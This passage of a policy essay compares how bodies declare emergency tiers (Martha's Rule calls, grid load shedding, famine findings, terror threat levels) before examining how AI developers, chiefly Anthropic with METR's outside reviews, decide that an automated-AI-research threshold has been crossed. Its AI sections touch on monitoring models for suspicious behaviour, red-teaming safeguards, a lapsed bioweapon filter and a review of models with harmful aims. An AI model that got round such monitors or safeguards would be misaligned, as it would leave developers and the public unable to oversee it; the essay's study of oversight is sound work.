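|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to some other change in treatment. About 19% of all calls therefore led to a change in care for a patient who was getting worse. Another 3,340 calls were still useful because they raised clinical problems such as delayed tests or medicines. By June, calls had led to more than 600 transfers and more than 2,100 other changes in treatment, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity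 services* (2026). By the end of July, hospitals had taken more than 19,000 calls, including 1,678 in July, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026).

Calls from staff are the best sign that hierarchy was an obstacle. These callers had clinical training, and most were right that the patient was deteriorating, yet they went outside their own team. Martha's parents make this point in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026). But the data don't record why staff called, and some may have found the helpline quicker.

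The scheme may do more to fill gaps in the criteria than to overcome reluctance. Hospitals use an early warning score, which combines readings such as pulse and temperature, to decide when to escalate. From June 2025 to March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration. In 1,816 of these cases (81%), the score was too low to trigger escalation, yet 69% of those patients needed a transfer or a change in treatment. Only the other 439 cases look like under-declaration in the strict sense, because the ordinary rules already required escalation. Of those patients, 82% needed a transfer or a change in treatment.

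None of this shows how many lives the rule has saved. There is no comparison group, and a ward might have treated some of these patients an hour later without any call. NHS England publishes the figures as management information and advises caution in reading them. A three-year study that began in 2026 will compare death rates, intensive care admissions and workloads across 221 hospital sites, according to NIHR's *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation*. (The NIHR is the government's funder of health research.)

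Calls from anxious families have not so far overwhelmed the review teams, which was one fear about the scheme. In March 2026 there were 1,180 calls and roughly 1.5 million admissions, or about 0.8 calls per 1,000 admissions, although the scheme had not reached every ward. The Australian hospitals that introduced emergency teams in the MERIT trial made 8.7 calls per 1,000. A trial of the scheme in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts needed no extra clinical staff, but it drew only 69 calls in about six months.

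The likelier failure is that the people who most need the number don't know about it. The NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes' *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026) combined case studies of three hospital trusts with a national survey. NHS England reports that 32% of the 2,047 people surveyed had heard of the rule and that people with higher education were four times as likely to know of it. The researchers also found barriers for isolated patients and for those with poor literacy or little English, so a right to call for help favours people who are used to complaining.

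### Cutting off a city to save the grid

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario without electricity, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later*. It began in northern Ohio, where overloaded power lines sagged into trees and switched off one after another. Operators can stop such a cascade by load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers so that the remaining lines aren't overloaded.

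The official investigation concluded that cutting 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have kept the failure local. The blackout took out about 61,800 megawatts. Judged by megawatts alone, even the larger cut was worth making if the chance of a cascade was above about 4%. But the operator who makes the cut shuts off power to hospitals, lifts and traffic lights in one city, and if it works, nobody can see that it prevented a blackout.

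The investigators therefore recommended shielding operators who shed load under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation. A 2006 follow-up published by the U.S. Department of Energy reported that some state regulators had said informally that this protection already existed, and that the federal regulator had offered to consider limits on liability case by case. The follow-up called the recommendation complete but said that protecting all operators would require a formal standard. It also warned that retaliation could be "a powerful disincentive" to acting in time.

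The industry's standards were firmer about authority. Those that became mandatory in 2007 required companies to give control-room staff the authority to act in real time, and the accompanying compliance measures covered cutting load without approval from higher up. Later versions dropped that separate standard, but they require the companies that run the grid to act to keep it reliable and to have plans for cutting load by hand quickly enough to help. Cutting load that quickly would be hard if operators had to wait for an executive.

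The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, used this kind of authority in February 2021. Generators froze during a winter storm, and at 01:20 on the 15th ERCOT ordered the first power cuts. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and operators had no time to consult anyone. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many of the remaining power stations would have begun to disconnect automatically, and the whole state could have lost power for weeks.

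The cuts lasted for days, and Texas counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from the cold. ERCOT's board dismissed its chief executive within weeks. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT was immune from lawsuits. The chief executive was dismissed over the whole disaster, not the decision to cut power, but a control-room operator might not have drawn that distinction.

Operators can't use their authority if they don't know there is an emergency. In Ohio in 2003, alarm software had failed about two hours before the cascade, and the operators did not realise how many lines they had lost. In September 2011, with the new standards in force, a cascade blacked out 2.7 million customers in the south-west in eleven minutes, and investigators again found that operators could not see enough of the grid. No well-known study has tested whether protected operators cut load sooner than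 unprotected ones.

### Famine, and assessors who do not govern

A government that admits to a famine on its territory invites blame for it. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), run by a partnership of UN agencies, aid organisations and others, is meant to make the finding independent of the government. It sorts areas into five phases, from minimal hunger to famine, and a group of independent experts, the Famine Review Committee, checks any proposed finding of famine. This is meant to keep stigma and the cost of responding from influencing the finding, since both fall on the government, not the committee.

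An area is in famine when it passes three thresholds:

| Measure | Famine threshold |
|---|---|
| Households with an extreme lack of food | At least 20% |
| Young children who are acutely malnourished | At least 30% by weight for height, or 15% by arm measurement |
| Deaths from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease | At least 2 per 10,000 people a day |

In a camp of 500,000 people, the last threshold means 100 deaths a day. Analysts may use the classification "famine with reasonable evidence" when they have good evidence for two of the measures and can reasonably infer the third.

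#### Sudan

The committee is only partly separate from government, because a working group led by the country's own government normally does the first analysis. In August 2024 the committee found famine in Zamzam, a huge camp for displaced people in Sudan's North Darfur. Reuters reported that Sudan's army-backed government had held up the group's work for months. The government denied that there was a famine, and on 23 December it withdrew from the IPC system, which it accused of issuing unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's sovereignty. The next day the committee published findings of famine in five areas.

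Aid officials replied that leaving the system would affect how much people knew about the hunger, not how many people were hungry. The committee continued its work without the government, and in November 2025 it also found famine in the besieged cities of El Fasher and Kadugli. In February 2026 the IPC warned that child malnutrition had passed the famine threshold in two more districts of North Darfur, but did not classify a famine there.

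#### Gaza

On 22 August 2025 the committee found famine, with reasonable evidence, in the governorate that contains Gaza City. More than half a million people across Gaza were already in the worst phase. Israel's government called the finding a lie based on information from Hamas and asked for it to be withdrawn. Israeli officials argued that the IPC had lowered the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15%, relied on partial surveys, and ignored the food then entering Gaza.

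The complaint about the 15% threshold was wrong. That figure applies to arm measurements, which are quicker to take than weight and height, and it had been in the IPC's rules for years. The question of deaths is harder, because in a population of about a million, the threshold for deaths implies about 200 a day from hunger and related disease, and the local health ministry had recorded far fewer. The committee answered that the system for recording deaths had collapsed, and that malnourished people often die at home of infections that nobody counts as hunger. Its rules allowed it to infer the deaths, but a finding made this way is closer to a precautionary declaration than most people would gather from the word "famine".

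In December 2025, after a ceasefire had let in more food, the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine. Because conditions had changed, this did not contradict the earlier finding of famine, though Israel took it as an admission that the earlier finding was false.

An assessor that faces no penalty for false alarms might declare famine too readily, and some of the IPC's partners may have an added incentive because they raise money to fight famines. But the committee has shown some restraint on Gaza. In June 2024 it declined to endorse a finding by FEWS NET, a US-funded famine-monitoring network, that famine had probably begun in the north. Reliance on a funder can also undermine an assessor's independence. In December 2024 FEWS NET withdrew a warning about northern Gaza after the US ambassador to Israel publicly attacked its population figures.

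The larger weakness is that declarations come late. Two of the three thresholds measure harm that has already happened, and a government or an army can keep out the people who would measure it. In Somalia in 2011, about half of some 258,000 deaths came before the UN declared famine, according to a widely repeated estimate. The committee can also project a famine before it starts, which helps, but aid money tends to come when famine is officially declared, and even then nobody is obliged to act.

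#### The British terrorism threat level

Britain separates the two jobs more completely. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a group of officials based at the headquarters of the security service MI5, sets the national terrorism threat level, from low to critical. Ministers announce the level but don't choose it, and officials decide separately what protection to put in place.

The centre has both raised and lowered the level quickly. It raised the level to critical on 23 May 2017, the day after a bomb killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester, and lowered it to severe four days later. Its independence does not guarantee that it will foresee an attack. In May 2005 the centre lowered the level, and six weeks later suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. A parliamentary committee judged the decision reasonable given what the centre knew, but the public has to take such judgements largely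 on trust because the evidence is secret. A famine finding, by contrast, comes with pages of data that critics can challenge. Neither arrangement has had a fair test, because nobody has had both kinds of assessor judge the same hazard.

### Asking for help in a crowd

Banks avoid the Federal Reserve's discount window because borrowing there looks like an admission of weakness. In August 2007, four of the largest US banks tried to remove the stigma by each borrowing $500 million and announcing it. But they also said they had plenty of money elsewhere, so a weak bank that borrowed would still have stood out.

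The Term Auction Facility, which began that December, worked better because the Federal Reserve chose the day and the amount, and a weak bank's bid was one among many. In the first auction, 93 banks bid for about $62 billion and shared $20 billion. They paid 4.65% interest, compared with 4.75% at the discount window. The facility's outstanding loans reached $493 billion in March 2009.

Banks used the auctions heavily and often paid extra to do so, which is good evidence that pooling reduced the stigma. It is less clear whether pooling also made the banking system safer. Economists at the New York Federal Reserve found that the auctions eased the strain in lending between banks, while John Taylor and John Williams, using similar data, found no clear effect. Both studies looked at interest rates, and neither tested whether the auctions led weak banks to ask for help sooner.

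Pooling applicants so that none stands out takes time, and a bank that needs cash tonight can't use an auction that pays out days later. Pooling also needs many applicants with the same kind of trouble, so it wouldn't help the only nuclear plant in a county. And the secrecy may not last. In 2010 Congress made the Federal Reserve name the banks that had used the auctions, and required it to name future discount window borrowers after about two years, so a banker deciding whether to borrow has to consider later disclosure as well as secrecy now.

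### Letting the tier take effect unless someone stops it

The manager of the invented dam could delay the evacuation by doing nothing. Suppose instead that the engineer's finding took effect after thirty minutes unless the manager overruled it in writing, with a reason. If the engineer reported at 02:20, the buses would leave at 02:50. The manager could still wait for another reading at dawn, but only by signing an order to stop the evacuation. Reversing the default counters any cause of delay that leads the manager to wait, including fear of a false alarm, and it also works when the manager is asleep or can't be reached.

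Air traffic control has used something like this for decades. Under international rules, controllers enter an "uncertainty phase" thirty minutes after they should have heard from an aircraft but haven't. If inquiries bring no news, they move to an alert phase and then, without needing proof of a crash, to a distress phase, in which rescuers search.

Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared from controllers' radar at 01:21 on 8 March 2014, and the rescue centre did not start work until 05:30. Within about twenty minutes of the disappearance, Vietnamese controllers asked where the plane was. But the airline's operations staff told Malaysian controllers that it was flying over Cambodia, because they were reading a display that projected its position from the flight plan. This false reassurance delayed the declaration. The rule for ruling out an emergency level needs to be about as strict as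 the rule for declaring one, and here it should have required radar or voice contact with the plane.

An assessor may also stop making findings that take effect automatically, because all the pressure that used to fall on the declarer now falls on the assessor. The European Union's rules on government deficits are an example. Since 2011, a fine proposed by the European Commission takes effect unless a large majority of member states votes it down within ten days. The aim was to stop governments from quietly sparing each other. In 2016, when Spain and Portugal had broken the rules, the Commission proposed a fine of zero.

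These examples come from outside emergency tiers or fit them only loosely. Arguments about reversing the default don't usually include a comparison of declaration times before and after the change, if one exists. The case for reversing it rests on reasoning and a few stories.

### What too many alarms cost

All of these remedies make declarations more likely, including wrong ones, which do real harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes in places with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people, presumably because people there had learned to ignore the sirens.

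Raising the alarm can also do serious harm. In August 1976 the authorities on the French island of Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people from around a volcano also called La Soufrière, while scientists argued in public about what it would do. No large eruption followed, but people stayed away for more than three months and lost harvests, wages and schooling.

The United States over-declared the threat of terrorism for years after the attacks of September 2001. In March 2002 the government introduced a five-colour threat scale, from green to red, and the national level never went below yellow, the third level. In early 2003, while the national level was orange, the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security. The level for air travel went to orange in August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to bomb airliners. It stayed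 there until the government scrapped the scale in 2011, so travellers heard the same airport announcement for almost five years.

The scale got stuck because an official who lowered the level a week before an attack would never have been forgiven, while the burden of leaving it at orange fell on cities, airlines and people standing in queues. Declarers in this position are blamed mostly for misses. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later said that others in the government had often pressed for orange on evidence he thought thin. Britain's analysts had similar reasons to be cautious, but they did not face voters, and their level went down as well as up.

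The replacement, which began in April 2011, had no permanent colour. The government would issue an alert only about a particular threat, and each alert would carry an end date. It then issued none for more than four years. In December 2015 it added a milder notice, the bulletin, which also expires. For several years officials replaced each bulletin at or near its expiry, so some notice was nearly always in force. There have since been periods with no bulletin, which never happened with the colours.

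### Rules for standing down

Even public-spirited officials are slower to declare a tier if they can't lower it quickly. Suppose a declaration would prevent a loss of 1,000 units if the emergency occurs, but causes a loss of 10 units for each day it is in force. If the official can lower the tier after two days, declaring it causes a loss of 20 units and is worthwhile when the probability of the emergency is above 2%. If the rules keep it in force for ten days, the loss is 100 units and the probability must be above 10%.

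An expiry date is the remedy with the fewest drawbacks, because somebody has to decide to continue the emergency level and explain why. The level could lapse while the hazard is still there, so the date should prompt a review some days ahead. An expiry date is also less effective when renewal becomes routine. Under a 1976 law, a US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. For more than four decades, presidents kept renewing the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979.

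Requiring a vote brings in people who did not make the original declaration. In France the government can declare a state of emergency alone, but only parliament can extend it past twelve days, by passing a law. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, parliament extended the state of emergency six times. It ended in November 2017, only after a new law had made many of the emergency police powers permanent. Members of parliament have the same fear as the official who might lower the colour, since another attack would make a vote against renewal look reckless. The US law of 1976 also requires Congress to consider ending each emergency every six months, and for decades Congress almost never did.

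Whether the declarer should also be able to lower the tier is less obvious. The declarer usually knows the situation best, and giving the power to someone else adds delay. But someone who has just evacuated a town has a reputation that depends on having been right. On Guadeloupe, the scientists on site remained divided, and the evacuation ended after a panel of outside experts met in November 1976 and judged the risk of a large eruption to be low.

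If the declarer's employer did not want an emergency declared, the opposite risk is that the declarer lowers the tier too soon. A rule can let one person raise the tier but require a second person, from outside the organisation, to agree before it is lowered. This guards against pressure from the employer, but it also delays lowering the tier, and on the figures above each extra day raises the probability needed to justify declaring by one percentage point. Requiring the second person to answer within a day or two would keep most of the protection while adding only a short delay.

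## How AI developers decide that their own thresholds are crossed

The companies that build the most capable AI models set their own thresholds, test their models against them, and decide when a model has crossed one. A nuclear shift manager who declares an emergency also works for the company that the declaration would embarrass, but uses criteria that the regulator approved beforehand. No US regulator approves an AI developer's thresholds, and there is no agreed way to measure some of the abilities they cover.

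### From a test result to a declaration

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its procedure in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The procedure begins with evaluations, or tests of what a model can do. One might check how much the model helps a novice plan a dangerous biology experiment, and another might give it a programming job that takes an engineer a day. Anthropic's specialists weigh the results and draft a risk report, which colleagues criticise. The report then goes to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it.

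Two Anthropic executives, co-founders Dario Amodei and Sam McCandlish, usually make the decision before they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with the power to choose some of the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic then publishes the report with some passages removed.

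Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 adds an earlier step, the alert threshold, which is a test result meant to come before a model reaches the dangerous level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, internal councils approve a response plan.

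| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Specialists on the staff | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who run the early-warning tests |
| Declarer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal councils |
| Time limit for declaring | None | None | None |
| Outside check | Compulsory in some cases; the trust can also ask for one | Outside testing when the company thinks it useful | Outside testing when the company thinks it useful |
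| Who may revise the thresholds | The board, on a proposal from the two declarers, after consulting the trust | Company leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The company, which reviews the framework every year |

Outsiders have been getting more access than these documents require. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and described it in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Each company still makes its own decision, though the assessors can criticise it.

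Anthropic's policy sets deadlines, but they start late. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The 30 days begin with that determination, so no deadline applies while executives are undecided. The manager of the invented dam could delay in the same way when the time limit began only once the manager felt sure. A risk report may also describe the company's situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a model crossed a threshold the day after that date and nobody made a determination, the public might not read about it for about seven months.

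The two people who declare a threshold crossed also propose any changes to the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out that the company has always been able to revise its commitments, regardless of the impression readers had formed. It did so five times between February and July 2026.

### What the AI research threshold measures

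The most disputed threshold in 2026 concerns AI research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, each generation could take less time to develop than the last, and every other dangerous ability could arrive sooner too. A safeguard that takes a year to build would then be ready too late.

Anthropic can declare this threshold met in either of two ways. It may find that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or it may find a "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

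- The company must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and not to more staff or computers.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, the amount of computing triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. At 1.97 times the old rate, it would be about 76-fold, and at 1.5 times, 27-fold.

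Doubling overall progress is a much higher bar than doubling what each researcher gets done. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Progress comes from larger computers as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes experiments on expensive computers as well as human effort. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of effort, so effort has to rise four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally and had no part in its assessment, guesses that effort might have to rise about tenfold in total.

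#### Changes to the definition

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, the lower of which a model would reach if it could fully automate entry-level research work. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy containing these thresholds, and the new list no longer included entry-level research.

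The rewritten policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. So Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, clarified that the phrase referred to the pace of progress. Anthropic would compare the actual pace with the pace it would expect if AI were contributing little to the research.

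On 8 July, version 3.4 added a second comparison, requiring the pace to also be double the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It made the condition about the trend stricter too. In April, it was enough that continuing the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but from July this had to seem likely.

Suppose a company's best sustained pace without much help from AI was 10 points a year on some index. The easy ideas have since run out, and the company would now manage only 5 without AI, but with AI it still manages 10. Under the April wording, this satisfies the first part of the definition, because the pace is double what it would be without AI. Under the July wording, the company would have to reach 20.

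Anthropic said it revised the threshold because AI might only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Progress would then continue at a steady pace, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of self-reinforcing progress. The reasoning is sound, but the revision made the threshold harder to meet, one week before the date for which Anthropic would next assess its models.

### From the August report to the November filing

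Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assessed the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of two, and kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day, the company was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because models now scored near the top of its best tests. When every new model passes a test, the test can't show how much better the latest one is.

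A small METR team was already working inside the company. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), between August and October the team examined scores for unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It also read the private version of the August report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both can be true, because an early warning is meant to start preparations while the risk is still low.

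The evaluators also found that the public statement was firmer than the evidence allowed. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

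The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed the pace three months later. Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the same weeks, and US law requires a company to describe the risks of its business to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it released a new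 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and wrote in the system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met.

The two November statements are consistent, because the system card was about one model, while the filing was based on the company's overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". If the July models did meet the criteria, the declaration came 118 days late.

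### What the declaration changed

The declaration stopped no work. Anthropic's plan for a company past this threshold has five parts:

- Pursue ambitious research projects on security.
- Keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by models.
- Assess the models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings.
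- Get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.
- Publish its progress on all of this, subject to outside review.

Part of this work began well before November, as Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Its policy also describes what every developer should be able to show at this point, including that even teams backed by powerful states could not cause catastrophe by stealing a model. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. It has promised to delay its work if it is clearly in the lead, or if all its competitors at this level can make a strong case that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't match them. The determination alone did not meet either condition.

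Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. On 10 November the company declared the threshold met without saying that any existing model crossed it, so a strict reader of the policy could argue that even this duty had not yet begun.

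Anthropic told investors that it was still working out the implications and would report further. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. So the public could learn of the declaration only from a paragraph in a share prospectus. A nuclear plant would have notified the authorities of an equivalent declaration within fifteen minutes.

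### Self-interest or a hard measurement

Anthropic may have delayed the declaration because of the money at stake, or its staff and METR's may have disagreed in good faith about a quantity that is hard to measure. Anthropic had prepared a prospectus for a planned share sale, and investors had valued the company at $965 billion in its last funding round before the sale. In June the US government had already made it restrict two of its models. Anthropic therefore had reason not to announce that its research might be slipping out of human control.

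Some of Anthropic's conduct also fits that reading. The public version of the August report was more reassuring than the private one. The July revision made the threshold harder to meet and reduced the number of employees who could check the result, because Anthropic would now show the complete report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. In February the company had reported that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. When its model Mythos Preview improved unusually fast, Anthropic credited human researchers and not AI, which matters because a doubling that owes little to AI doesn't count towards the threshold. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as calling its interviews with those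 researchers its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

But the financial motive is weaker than it looks. C in the cost test was small for Anthropic, because declaring did not oblige it to pause. Investors may even have welcomed the news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to automate AI research, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors who bought shares on that basis would be glad to hear that the plan was working. Companies also have a reason to list risks in a prospectus, since investors can sue over a risk the company left out but have little to complain about if a listed risk never materialises.

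#### How far apart the estimates are

The case for honest disagreement rests mainly on the numbers. METR's most open evidence is a composite of many tests, which Anthropic adapted from an index by the research group Epoch AI. Brinsa and Lorica report how much the result depends on the method.

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 | Rise in the index after October 2025, compared with before |
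| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same, with other assumptions about how hard the tasks are |
| 1.4 times | The same, with other developers' models included |
| About 1.7 times | The part of the speed-up that is due to AI |
| About 12 times | How much faster staff felt they were working |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It is too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, so even an honest assessment could not have settled which side of the line Anthropic was on in July. The index covers tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate or understate progress on messier work.

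The figure of 1.7 for the speed-up due to AI comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives it from METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Treating the 80% as an exponent gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. On that figure, Anthropic had not yet doubled the pace it would have managed without AI, so it had not crossed the threshold under either the April or the July wording. Cotra, using the same METR report, compared the current pace with the company's own earlier record and concluded it had probably crossed the threshold. The definition requires both comparisons, so well-informed people who emphasise different ones will reach different answers.

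People with nothing to gain from a low estimate of the speed-up had expected one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. An earlier estimate from METR's side suggested a larger effect. In July, Kwa (2026) inferred that each researcher's output had more than doubled, based on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa's colleagues disagreed, and the threshold does not measure output per researcher.

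Measurement is also getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's tests of public models two weeks after the assessment (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Anthropic wrote in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". An official could use that difficulty to hide a crossing, but the outside evaluators encountered it too.

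#### The redactions

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish, one of the two declarers, added on X that the details were commercially sensitive and acknowledged that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it and noted that readers now had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

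The reason is serious, because a report that taught rivals to automate their research faster would worsen the danger the threshold is meant to flag. But a company that wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart because the same deletions serve both. Anthropic did let METR state where the deletions affected METR's conclusions, and it published a finding that embarrassed the company. An earlier METR review, of the section on models with harmful aims, came out in October under terms that let Anthropic veto all of it. The company removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also credits the August report with disclosing alarming facts that the company could have withheld.

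#### What Anthropic expected in July

Much of the argument about 1.97 overlooks that the definition allows Anthropic to "expect" a doubling rather than observe one. The company's central estimate in July was just under two, and models were improving quickly, so it could reasonably have expected to pass two within months. If it did expect that, and expected AI to be a substantial cause, it had arguably met its own criteria before it published the August report.

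The definition sets no time limit on the expectation. Read literally, it means that a developer that expects a doubling in ten years has already crossed the threshold, which can't be the intention. But if only the very near future counts, "expect" adds almost nothing to "observe". A nuclear shift manager may declare a tier early when reaching it looks imminent, and Anthropic's executives could have answered the question if it had a similar limit, such as six months. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic would not let it publish them, so the public can't tell what the company expected in July or what changed by November.

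On the published evidence, honest uncertainty explains the August finding better than concealment does. The wording of the public report is harder to excuse, because Anthropic had written "plausible" in private and "not yet" in public. Self-interest may still have influenced the finding. The auditors whom Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman studied unknowingly favoured whoever paid them, and such bias can easily affect how a developer judges a result within a few per cent of the threshold. Here it could have influenced which comparison Anthropic chose or which sentence it published, without anyone lying. Some reformers would therefore give the decision to outside evaluators.

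### Thresholds declared as a precaution

Developers have acted on other thresholds before anyone showed that a model had crossed them. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stronger protections against the theft of its models and against their use to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these safeguards, but applied them because it could not rule this out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model.

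The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force encouraged that choice. It allowed the company to release a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. Doubt therefore led the company to apply the safeguards, much as an unverified fire alarm at a nuclear plant leads to an emergency declaration after thirty minutes. The present AI research threshold, by contrast, counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so doubt changes nothing unless the company chooses to act on a forecast.

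Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In July 2025 the company began treating ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. It did the same the next month with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

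These precautions were much less expensive than a halt, and adopting them did not require either company to agree that its main line of research was the danger. Each company could still sell its model, with filters that blocked dangerous requests and sometimes harmless ones from biologists. When L is the harm from a deliberate epidemic and C is only the cost of a filter, even a small probability passes the cost test.

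A declared safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The company had declared the tier promptly but took eleven months to find that part of the response was missing. Eight days before the declaration, it had also narrowed the accompanying security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant risks did not depend much on a few employees stealing the model. That may be right, but in July 2026 Anthropic again revised a rule shortly before having to apply it.

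### A release that OpenAI held back

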